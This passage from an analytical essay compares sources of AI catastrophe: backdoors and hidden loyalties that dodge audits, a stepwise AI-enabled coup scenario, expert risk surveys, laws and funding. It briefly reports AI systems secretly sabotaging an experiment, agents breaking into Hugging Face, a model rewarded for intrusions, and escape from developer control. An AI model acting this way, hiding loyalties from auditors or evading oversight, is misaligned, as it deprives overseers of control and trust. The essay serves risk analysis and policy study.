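*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes such loyalties from simpler backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it is given a particular phrase. Backdoors are already feasible. Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to put one into models of various sizes. But Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the intelligence and awareness of their situation to scheme for someone across many different circumstances, though they may soon gain them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes an experiment on small models in which auditors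 who only questioned the models usually missed a hidden loyalty to one politician, whereas checks on the training data could detect it. Outside auditors can make such checks only if the developer shares the data, and the developer's own leaders may have planted the loyalty.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to abilities that could decide a struggle for power, such as hacking, weapons design and military planning. If Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models for internal use, as both are considering, fewer outsiders will be able to match the companies' leaders. A lead of a few months might be long enough to break into a government's networks, but probably not to build a drone army.

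### How a chief executive or a president might do it

The table follows an imaginary head of a frontier developer who plans to take over a country.

| What happens | The check that fails |
|---|---|
| Agents do most of the company's research, so the chief executive can train a model with very few helpers | Employees who would refuse or warn outsiders |
| A trusted engineer gives the model a hidden loyalty to the chief executive | Internal reviewers and outside auditors, who never see the relevant training data |
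| The army and several ministries buy the model for planning, communications and drones | Government testers, who find nothing wrong, and rival suppliers, whose models are worse |
| The company keeps its best hacking model to itself | The state's cyber defenders, who have nothing comparable |
| In a crisis, the army's systems start to follow the chief executive | Soldiers, because drones have replaced too many of them |

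Amodei notes that AI companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, and that it would be illegal, or at least very suspicious, for them to build the tools of an AI dictatorship. Hidden loyalties are important in this scenario because they would let the chief executive use the state's own weapons. At least one engineer would still have to keep the plot secret. Amodei suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accounting for it.

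A head of state could act more openly, for example by insisting that the army buy only AI systems that obey the chain of command without exception. This would sound sensible, since no army wants drones that refuse orders in battle. A supplier that objected would lose the contract, so suppliers' own limits on their systems would be the first check to fail.

Over the next few years, AI systems replace many soldiers, analysts and officials, and the government loses the people most likely to refuse an illegal order. The president then has AI search commercial data and recordings of public places for likely opponents. Privacy law doesn't prevent this, because it rests on the assumption that nobody could sift so much material. Amodei thinks that recording all public conversations would probably be constitutional in the US. Finally, the president ignores a court ruling and postpones an election.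 The courts and the legislature can't stop this, because they rely on officials, and in the end on armed force, to carry out their decisions, and most of the armed force now answers to the president.

This kind of power grab need not look like a coup, so people might never agree on when to start resisting. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cites research finding that democracies now decline more often because elected leaders extend their own powers than because soldiers seize the capital.

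Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes banning fully autonomous weapons at home and giving a court or legal panel an off switch for those used abroad. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups. This training is risky too, because an AI system that decides which orders are legitimate is harder for anyone to control. In the simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly ruined an experiment that it thought was wrong. A system that openly refused and left the decision to a judge would be much safer.

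### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 showed how much protection a supplier's limits can offer. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. After the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

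The courts disagreed about whether this was legal. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety and blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that overly restricted models might shut down during a military operation. In October, 17 former officials asked the court to reconsider and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent (2026) in DefenseScoop.

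None of this suggests that anyone was planning a power grab. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses. One can also fairly object to Anthropic's position, because a company that decides what an elected government's army may do has a power that voters did not give it.

Still, the dispute suggests that a supplier's ethical limits are a weak check. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which gives other suppliers a reason not to set similar limits. By September, the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work to other models (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Contract records that The Intercept obtained by suing the government show that the military also works closely with OpenAI, Google and xAI (Biddle, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026). A promise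 to stick to lawful purposes protects people only as well as the law does, and the law may not cover what AI makes possible. The August ruling is more encouraging because it went against the president on a matter of military supply, although a ruling restrains a government only while officials obey it.

### Would such a plot succeed?

Nobody has yet used AI to carry out a coup, so the case rests mostly on historical comparisons and imagined scenarios. Kapp's fall shows that a ruler needed other people's cooperation in 1920, but it does not show that AI can replace that cooperation.

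Existing institutions may also stop a plotter. In a large democracy, a plotter has to deal with courts, regional governments, rival agencies, journalists and several AI companies with similar models. Drones and data centres still need people to build and repair them, so nobody could rule entirely through machines in the next few years. But if AI did most of the work, a plotter might need only a few thousand loyal supporters, whereas Kapp would have needed hundreds of thousands of willing officials and workers.

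Several separate systems help less than they seem to if the same people can disable them all. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that dividing control is useful only if no single coalition can block every route to recovery. Amodei similarly argues that even if several countries had equally good AI and could not conquer one another, each government could still repress its own population, which would have no powerful AI of its own.

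One objection is that a group that cannot align its AI cannot use it to rule. If a would-be dictator's drones pursue goals of their own, the dictator does not control them. A successful human takeover would therefore need alignment to work fairly well, at least in the sense that the AI obeys one person. So if alignment turns out to be very hard, there is good reason to doubt that power grabs are the main danger.

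The possibility that an AI would turn on a plotter does little to protect everyone else, because the plotter only has to believe that the AI is loyal. In a comment on the online version of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argued that a human coup attempt would also make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power, because the plotter would have to trust them with weapons and could not easily use other people to keep them in check.

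### Would a human ruler be better than an AI ruler?

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a self-described rough research note, tentatively rejects the common assumption that any human ruler would be better than a hostile AI. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers can reward AI systems for being kind and honest. The average AI might therefore behave better than the average human.

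But the average is the wrong comparison, because only certain humans and certain AI systems would seize power. Suppose that moral character has a score, with higher numbers for better character, and that scores follow a bell curve. Humans average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. AI systems average 1, but nobody knows much about their future values, so their standard deviation is 3. If only those who score below −2 seize power, the humans who do so average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6. The AI systems are better on average and still produce the worse tyrants. (The numbers are invented. Forethought makes the point with a graph.)

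Forethought weakens this argument by suggesting that whether an AI system seizes power may depend less on how good its aims are than on whether it respects rules and people's authority. A system that cared about human welfare could still take over because it thought it could do a better job than people. If so, an AI takeover would be strong evidence that the system's developers had failed to make it defer to people, but weaker evidence that its values were bad in other ways.

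People who would seize a country also tend to be unusually self-obsessed or ruthless, and some are sadistic or vengeful, which seems less likely in an AI. A cruel human ruler could make life worse than death for many people. But much cruelty is a means of getting or keeping power, so a ruler with no rivals and nearly unlimited wealth might have less reason to be cruel.

Evidence from 2026 weakens the case for Forethought's optimism about AI systems. Forethought assumes that developers mostly reward good behaviour, but OpenAI found that it had rewarded its research model for breaking into systems. Forethought does anticipate part of this problem, warning that future models may spend most of their training on automated tasks that reward them for being productive rather than kind. Such a system might fill the world with projects that no human would value, even if it had no wish to hurt anyone.

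There is also a simple argument for preferring the human. Nearly all people care about friendship, pleasure, children and other things that make human life worth living, and even a tyrant usually wants some people around. A ruler with those interests would probably let humanity survive, while an AI with strange goals might not. One online commenter on the Forethought note recalled that several people who had considered the question earlier had also concluded that a human takeover was probably better. This argument seems stronger than Forethought's if the main concern is extinction, but not if it is deliberate cruelty.

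### Could a ruler improve, and what if the ruler did not?

A human ruler might also become a better person. A dictator with secure power and excellent AI advisers could spend decades studying ethics, listen to people who had suffered under the regime and eventually give power back. Someone who had seized power out of fear of a rival might be especially likely to relax.

Dictators choose their own advisers. An AI trained for loyalty might flatter its master, as people who depend on a ruler's favour have always had reasons to do. Elections, free newspapers and the threat of revolt force rulers to notice their mistakes. A ruler who had removed all of these would hear criticism only if they wanted it, and people who seize power probably rarely do.

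Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that a regime with AI might also survive its dictator's death. AI police and officials could keep enforcing the dead ruler's instructions, and they would not split into factions over the succession if they all had the same aims. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* uses the word "totalitarianism" for scenarios in which AI gives one harmful set of values complete power over nearly everyone.

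Even well-meaning rulers could do great harm by making their values permanent. If the governments of 1750 had done this, slavery might still be legal in most of the world, and many of the people responsible would have thought themselves decent. Present-day values probably contain mistakes just as serious and as hard to see. That is a reason to fear permanent rule by any small group, including one with admirable aims.

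### Greed without a plot

Selfish people can also cause a catastrophe without wanting to rule a country. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024) counts reckless use of AI without adequate safeguards as misuse, alongside deliberate harm. Owners and managers collect most of the profit from moving fast, while the public bears most of the risk.

Suppose releasing a model a month early would earn a company $2 billion but add a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $10 billion, so the early release is a bad deal overall. But shareholders can lose only the value of their shares. If the company is worth $1 trillion, their expected loss is at most $1 billion, so the early release is worth it to them.

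Selfishness differs from a coordination failure because it can lead a developer to neglect safety even when it has no rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a disaster is as bad for the winning team as for everyone else, so a team with no competitors would take every precaution. A selfish monopolist might be in less of a hurry than a company with competitors, because its customers could not go elsewhere, but it would still have a reason to skip a precaution that mostly protected strangers.

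The remedies differ too. An agreement between companies would do nothing about a developer that has no rivals. Making a company pay for the harm it causes would help with small disasters, but no company can pay $10 trillion. For the largest risks, someone has to intervene before a model's release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that outside experts test the most powerful models and that the government be able to block those that fail, much as aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft.

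Direct evidence that greed has caused dangerous decisions is hard to find. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarises a warning from Amodei that AI leaders will be tempted to play down risks and hide alarming test results. Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have told reporters they fear their managers will put profit first. But OpenAI's staff may simply have misjudged the warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic has also published embarrassing details of its models' break-ins, which a company determined to hide its problems would not have done.

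Greed is also a poor explanation for knowingly risking human extinction, since the executives would die with everyone else. They would have to believe the risk was small or value the rewards more than other people do. A person with billions of dollars in shares has a strong motive to believe the risk is small. A 60-year-old who hopes AI will cure ageing may accept a gamble that a 20-year-old would refuse, and the 20-year-old currently has no say in the decision.

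## What do expert surveys and official rules treat as most serious?

Governments and companies have to set priorities before anyone has settled these arguments, and one way to do so is to survey many experts. In the most detailed attempt so far, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of AI risk.

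Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland led the study, which used the Delphi method. In three rounds between September and November 2025, experts answered the same questions, reading each other's anonymous ratings and reasons between rounds. The method lets people correct misunderstandings and change their minds without deferring to whoever is most senior. 214 experts completed all three rounds. Each rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

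For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm that is harder to measure, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

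On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual. The five with the highest expected severity were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and false information.

### How the four sources compare

The survey's categories do not exactly match the four sources, so the table shows the closest matches and lists selfish human aims in a separate row.

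| Source | Closest category in the survey | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | None | – | – |
| Misaligned values | AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Security failure | AI security vulnerabilities | Not among the five most severe risks | At least 5% |
| Security failure (misuse) | Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
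| Coordination failure | Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |
| Selfish human aims | Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
| Any of them | Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |

The survey splits loss of control across several categories, so it cannot show whether experts consider it the most serious risk. An AI that copies itself to escape its developers could fall under "AI pursuing its own goals" or "dangerous capabilities", while people gradually handing decisions over to machines falls under "loss of human agency".

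It also splits security risks across categories. Theft of a model is a security vulnerability, but if terrorists used the stolen model to make a virus, an expert might count the deaths under weapons. Power centralization has the opposite problem, since it combines coups with ordinary economic inequality. An expert who rated it highly may have been thinking of inequality rather than coups.

The category "dangerous capabilities" has the highest chance of catastrophe but is the least helpful for choosing a cause to work on. Saeri and colleagues define it as abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that AI needs such abilities to cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about what would turn them into harm.

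Competition has almost exactly the same average severity as dangerous capabilities and weapons (3.49 out of 5), but a lower chance of catastrophe. Peter Slattery, who co-authored the survey, calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks", as Kristin Burnham reports in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. If a company rushed out a model with bad values and the model killed a million people, experts could reasonably count the disaster under competition, misalignment or dangerous capabilities, so the 17% for competition doesn't measure how much risk would disappear if the race ended.

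The order of the leading risks is also uncertain because their 95% confidence intervals overlap: 12% to 25% for power centralization, 12% to 22% for competition and 17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities. A separate question gives some support to two of the leading risks. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, including risks outside their own field, the most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (27%) and power centralization (24%).

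### Which risks do experts think people can reduce?

The experts expected mitigations to help with every risk, but some more than others. The figure for competition fell the most, from 17% to 7%, while the figure for power centralization fell only from 18% to 11%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and inequality and unemployment also stayed above 10%. So did environmental harm, which fell from 17% to 12% according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*.

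The scenario assumes that organisations and governments make an effort to reduce the risks, but competition is one of the main reasons they might not. In effect, the experts were judging how dangerous a race would be after the racers had agreed to take some precautions. The 7% does not measure how hard it would be to get them to agree, so it does not show that competition is the simplest problem to solve.

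The high remaining risk from power centralization is easier to explain, because technical safeguards do little against the people who control them. One expert called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the people developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

Differences between the other risks are too small to support firm conclusions. Relative to its starting level, misalignment fell by 47%, dangerous capabilities by 44%, weapons by 43% and power centralization by 39%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. The researchers also did not ask the experts which measures would work or what they would cost.

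*Expert Survey* (2025) ranked lines of research into AI reliability and security by multiplying each one's importance by its tractability. Forecasting what AI will be able to do came first, and six of the top ten involved better tests for dangerous abilities. Research on how AI agents interact also scored well, which seems well judged now that about 1,200 OpenAI agents have organised themselves on a message board. The ranking doesn't show which causes of risk are most serious, because the same research can address several causes. Testing for dangerous abilities, for example, could help against both terrorists and misaligned agents.

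In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a more specific question about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. It surveyed biosecurity experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. With compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and stronger safeguards on AI models, the estimate fell to 0.4%. A government could act on that result because it concerns particular measures, although it covers only one danger.

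### What the 10% does and does not mean

The survey's threshold for a catastrophe is far below extinction. A disaster that costs $100 billion counts even if it kills nobody, so one as costly as Hurricane Katrina would qualify. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) puts the odds of AI-enabled weapons or other harm on a scale that "could kill millions" at about one in five, but the survey's figures also include these less deadly disasters.

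In the full scale published by MIT FutureTech, the same top level includes an "existential threat to humanity" and "authoritarian lock-in". Experts were told to use the highest level that any type of harm reached. One expert could therefore give cyberattacks 20 points because of their likely cost while another gave misalignment 20 points because it might kill everyone, and the two answers would look identical in the results.

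Readers also cannot combine the figures into one overall probability. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of inference because the experts did not estimate a combined probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. A single event could also count under several headings.

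Some results suggest the estimates are too high. Even with mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for every risk, including exposure to toxic content and AI systems that work worse for some groups. One expert wrote that toxic content alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five years. People who have to divide 100 points among five boxes may put a few in each just because they hesitate to rule anything out.

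The experts also rated risks they had chosen to study, and some had volunteered for the panel. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Forecasters in tournaments that used a threshold of about 800 million deaths put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. Much of the gap between these estimates and the panel's comes from the higher threshold, so it does not show how much the specialists exaggerated.

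Some of the risk might exist without AI. In a comment on Slattery's online announcement, *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), Vasco Grilo asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered all sources of risk. If not, the disasters might happen even without AI, and AI might be associated with them only because people now use it for almost everything.

These problems cast more doubt on the exact figures than on the case for action. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that most established risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Even if the experts' estimates were ten times too high, each leading risk would still carry about a 2% chance of catastrophe, and few people would accept those odds of a dam failing above their town.

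The estimates are also old for this field. The final round took place in November 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The same experts might now score misalignment and security vulnerabilities higher.

### Do people who expect extinction rank causes differently?

An earlier survey, published in 2021, covered only existential catastrophes. In 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each of several scenarios was to have been responsible.

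Three of the five named scenarios involved AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. In one, a single superintelligence took over. In another, many AI systems behaved well until something unusual happened, then all switched to their real goals at the same time. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes the third, slower scenario as AI getting better and better at raising measurable numbers, such as votes or profits, without achieving what those numbers are supposed to represent. The other two scenarios were deliberate misuse and a war made worse by AI.

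No scenario was a clear favourite among the researchers, who disagreed widely and had little confidence in their own answers. This suggests that people who worry about extinction don't all have the same scenario in mind. The survey predates ChatGPT, so opinions may have changed.

AI researchers in general seem to worry more about what people will do with AI. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023. For each of six scenarios, including false information, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality, more than half thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted. These concerns are closer to the MIT survey's emphasis on weapons, power and false information than to the 2021 list. But Clarke, Carlier and Schuett chose which scenarios to offer, so the contrast partly reflects the questions.

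A 2022 forecasting tournament run by Ezra Karger and colleagues provides better evidence that the threshold matters. Superforecasters gave nuclear war about a 4% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 and AI about a 2% chance. But they gave AI about a 0.4% chance of causing human extinction and nuclear war less than 0.1%. The order reversed presumably because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and nothing would still be trying to kill them.

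The same reasoning may apply to different kinds of AI catastrophe. A stolen model might help criminals cause $100 billion of damage, but killing everyone would be much harder, and few criminals would want to. As the threshold rose, a misaligned system that opposed recovery would become relatively more important, and so would a permanent dictatorship if "existential" includes outcomes that people survive.

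None of these surveys asked the same people to rank the causes of AI catastrophe at both thresholds, so it is unclear how much the threshold affects the rankings. People who think AI will probably kill everyone are also more likely to become alignment researchers, and their work then keeps their attention on misalignment. Chin notes that work on catastrophic risks and work on existential risks sometimes lead to different recommendations. Chin cites one paper that recommends making catastrophe from superintelligence a major research priority and another that recommends putting resources into more peripheral systems first.

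Experts still disagree about whether extinction deserves much weight. For *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), ABC News asked analysts about AI escaping control and killing millions of people or everyone. Slattery gave the scenario credence but stressed that it is uncertain whether AI could rapidly improve itself. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University thought the media hyped existential risk far more than its likelihood warranted.

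### What the rules cover

Lawmakers have been more selective than the experts. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires developers of the most advanced models to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Unlike the MIT survey, the chapter separates these outcomes from their causes, listing misalignment, power-seeking and vulnerability to theft as sources of risk.

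California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is binding. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The financial threshold is a hundredth of the MIT survey's. The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

- A model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
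- A model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- A model evades the control of its developer or user.

Large developers must also publish how they protect unreleased model weights and how they manage the risks of using models internally. Cotra's hypothetical takeover begins with this kind of internal use.

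The companies' own policies are similar. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment. Anthropic's policy covers biological and chemical weapons, automated research and misaligned models. All three treat security mainly as protection against other risks.

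| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loss of control** | One of the four risks | One of the three routes to catastrophe | Partly, through self-improvement or misalignment |
| **Misaligned values** | A source of risk | Not named as a cause | A category at Google DeepMind; a subject for further research at OpenAI |
| **Security failure** | A source of risk, with required protections | Required protections for weights | Protections that depend on a model's abilities |
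| **Competition** | Not among the four risks | Not among the three routes | No category |
| **Power grabs** | Concentration of power is only an example of other risks to consider | Not among the three routes | No category |

The gaps do not match the experts' judgement. In the MIT survey, experts gave competition and power centralization about the same chance of causing a catastrophe as misalignment. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* concludes that recent policy suggests policymakers are responding mainly to risks that fit existing security frameworks, rather than to all the risks experts identify.

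For competition, the gap mostly reflects the limits of rules that apply to a single company. A developer can test whether its model helps people make nerve gas, but it cannot test whether it has too many rivals or commit to reducing their number. Rules can still weaken a race indirectly, because a careful company loses less by protecting its weights and publishing its safety plans if every large developer has to do the same. But like the White House Accord, these rules set no limit on the pace of development, so much of the competitive pressure remains.

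This excuse is weaker for power grabs, because one company can do a lot to prevent them. It could record who uses its strongest internal models, require several people to approve large uses of computing power, and let outsiders check its training data for hidden loyalties. A law could require these measures without mentioning coups. SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, which might help expose a plot.

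Governments have a harder time regulating AI risks that they themselves create. SB 53, California's main AI safety law, excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government. If a president used legal powers to build an army of obedient machines, that would not qualify as a catastrophic risk under the law. California has limited authority over federal agencies, so the exclusion does not necessarily mean that its lawmakers considered the danger small.

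## How can one cause take priority when a catastrophe needs several?

Each danger in a survey or law has to go under some heading, but a real disaster can fit under several. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, had at least three causes, and removing any one of them would have prevented it. People can still reasonably give one cause priority if they explain in what sense it comes first.

### Four meanings of "main cause"

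Take an example with invented numbers. Over some period, there is a 3% chance that AI systems take over, a 1.5% chance that criminals start a catastrophic pandemic with a stolen model, and a 1.5% chance that a leader seizes power with obedient AI. That makes just under 6% in all. The "main cause" of catastrophe could then be any of the following:

- Security failure, because it is present in most of the catastrophes. The criminals have to steal the model and a rogue AI has to get past its safeguards, so weak security plays a part in 4.5 of the 6 percentage points.
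- Loss of control, because it has the largest share of the probability (3 points).
- Competition, because it is furthest upstream. It may be why developers neglected both security and alignment.
- Misaligned values, because they are the best target for the next unit of effort, such as the next million dollars. This would be so if alignment research were making quick progress while work on the other problems had stalled.

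Two people could agree on every number and still name different main causes. Only the last meaning tells them how to spend the money.

A cause's presence in most catastrophes is an especially poor reason by itself to prioritize it, since AI's growing capability is present in all of them. People who want developers to stop building more capable systems, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, in effect target that growth. Most others hope to keep the capability and prevent catastrophe by addressing another cause.

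### Causes that multiply

Suppose a takeover requires three conditions. There is a 40% chance that a powerful system has misaligned goals. If it does, there is a 30% chance that its safeguards fail. If they fail, there is a 25% chance that the damage escalates until people cannot regain control. The chance of a takeover is then 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.03, or 3%.

Halving any of these figures cuts the risk from 3% to 1.5%, even though misaligned goals are more likely than escalation. Eliminating any one condition would remove the whole 3%, so people who prioritize any one of them can truthfully say it is responsible for all of the risk.

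Competition works differently, by making other conditions more likely. Suppose it raises the chances of misaligned goals and of failed safeguards each by half. Without it, those chances would be about 27% and 20%, and the risk of takeover would be about 1.3%. Ending competition would lower the risk by about 1.7 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.5 points from halving the chance of misaligned goals.

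But the attempt might fail. If the same sum could buy either a 10% chance of ending competition or a 50% chance of halving misalignment, the first would be worth about 0.17 points on average and the second 0.75. Competition would be the better target only if the chance of ending it were above 45%.

Halving the effect of competition, so that it raised each chance by a quarter, would still save about 0.9 points, more than half the benefit of ending it. A 50% chance of doing that would be worth 0.46 points. An upstream cause deserves priority only if someone has a realistic way to change it, and that depends on who is acting. For example, a machine-learning researcher has almost no influence over a treaty, while a head of government who doesn't know how to train a model may have a great deal.

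Making one condition less likely also reduces the value of work on the others. If better safeguards cut the 30% to 15%, halving the chance of misalignment would lower the risk of catastrophe by only 0.75 percentage points.

### Risks that add

The risk from a single path to catastrophe is the product of the probabilities of its conditions, and the total risk is roughly the sum of the risks from separate paths. Preventing every AI takeover would therefore still leave a combined risk of about 3% from the pandemic and the power grab in the example.

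In their case against racing to AGI, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a catastrophe as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. They list five routes to one: takeover by misaligned AGI, world domination by people with aligned AGI, a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first, repeated disruptions that weaken society until it collapses, and gradual disempowerment. They argue that these routes rest on different assumptions, so someone who rejects one route has little reason to reject the rest.

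Reducing the risk from every route slightly can lower the total risk more than greatly reducing the risk from one. If each of the five routes had a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe (another invented figure), the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 23%. Halving the risk from one route would lower the total to about 21%, while reducing all five from 5% to 4% would lower it to about 18%.

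Competition might make every route to catastrophe more dangerous, which is the best argument for working on it. In the earlier example, suppose competition also raised the risks of a pandemic and a power grab by half. Ending it would then lower the total risk by about 2.7 points, and work on competition would need a 28% chance of success to match the work on misalignment.

But the five routes are less independent than the argument suggests. A preventive war and world domination both depend on the idea that AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage. If AI systems reliably obey people, takeover becomes less likely and misuse more likely, so those two risks are unlikely to peak together.

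### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

One common test for choosing between problems looks at their scale, tractability and neglectedness. For AI risk, it can take the form of a product:

*risk removed per extra dollar = (risk removed ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars)*

Scale is the risk that would disappear if someone solved the problem, tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage increase in effort that one more dollar represents. Multiplying the three gives the risk that one more dollar would remove. If every doubling of a field's workforce solves the same share of its problem, adding one person to a field of 50 solves as large a share of its problem as adding 20 people to a field of 1,000.

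80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, uses this test to rank the world's problems. Its *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* places three nearly level at the top: loss of control of advanced AI, AI-enabled concentration of power, and engineered pandemics. 80,000 Hours added concentration of power near the top in June 2025, as it announced in *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025). The current list also includes, lower down, the danger that competition will make people cede control to AI step by step and the danger that malicious people will use AI to create new weapons. Weak security at AI companies has no entry of its own.

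80,000 Hours bases its ranking on where it thinks one more person would do the most good, not on how large each danger is. It says it is "pretty sure" that the order is wrong in at least some ways. It also draws on advice from Forethought, whose researchers wrote *AI-enabled coups*, so its high ranking of power grabs does not independently support Forethought's view.

### Where the people and money go

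*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), the best-known count of staff, estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy. Among the technical organisations it listed, those specialising in AI security had 21 staff in total, those specialising in AI control had 11, and the one studying the risk of a permanent bad regime had two. Interpretability organisations, which try to work out what happens inside a model, had about 120.

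These figures are rough. McAleese estimated them from team pages, LinkedIn and publications, and put each organisation in a single category, so all 40 Anthropic staff in the technical list count as interpretability researchers. One commenter suspected the true total was 50–100% higher.

80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control, and only tens on AI-enabled concentration of power. The gap is large, but these figures probably overstate it, because the 1,000 is based on McAleese's count, which includes 500 people in non-technical work.

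Funding has grown much faster than staff numbers. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the grant-maker, formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. It is also giving over $70 million to Redwood Research, which is known for work on AI control.

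Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what the other funders will give. Its 2026 estimates total about $1.9 billion, with some money counted twice, and more than half comes from Coefficient Giving. The table shows five funders with clearly different emphases.

| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Technical safety, security and building up the field |
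| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | Resilience to biological and cyber threats, model safety, young people |
| Macroscopic | Up to $100 million | Misuse, cooperation between AI systems, AI welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | About $100 million | International cooperation, including with China; safety work in Asia and Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Reducing existential risk, including through speed limits, liability laws and off-switches |

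Funders mostly sort grants by type of work, so their records don't show how much goes to each of the four sources. The largest sums clearly favour technical research. Technical work also made up about 60% of the events in the field's history that *A genealogy of AI safety* records for 2024–2026. Yet Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found new organisations, warns of "critical, basic problems that no one owns". It compares AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators.

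Coefficient Giving says that staff time is now the main limit on its impact, and that there are too few people to work on all the promising projects. An additional donor may therefore achieve less than one would have a year ago, and an additional capable founder may achieve more.

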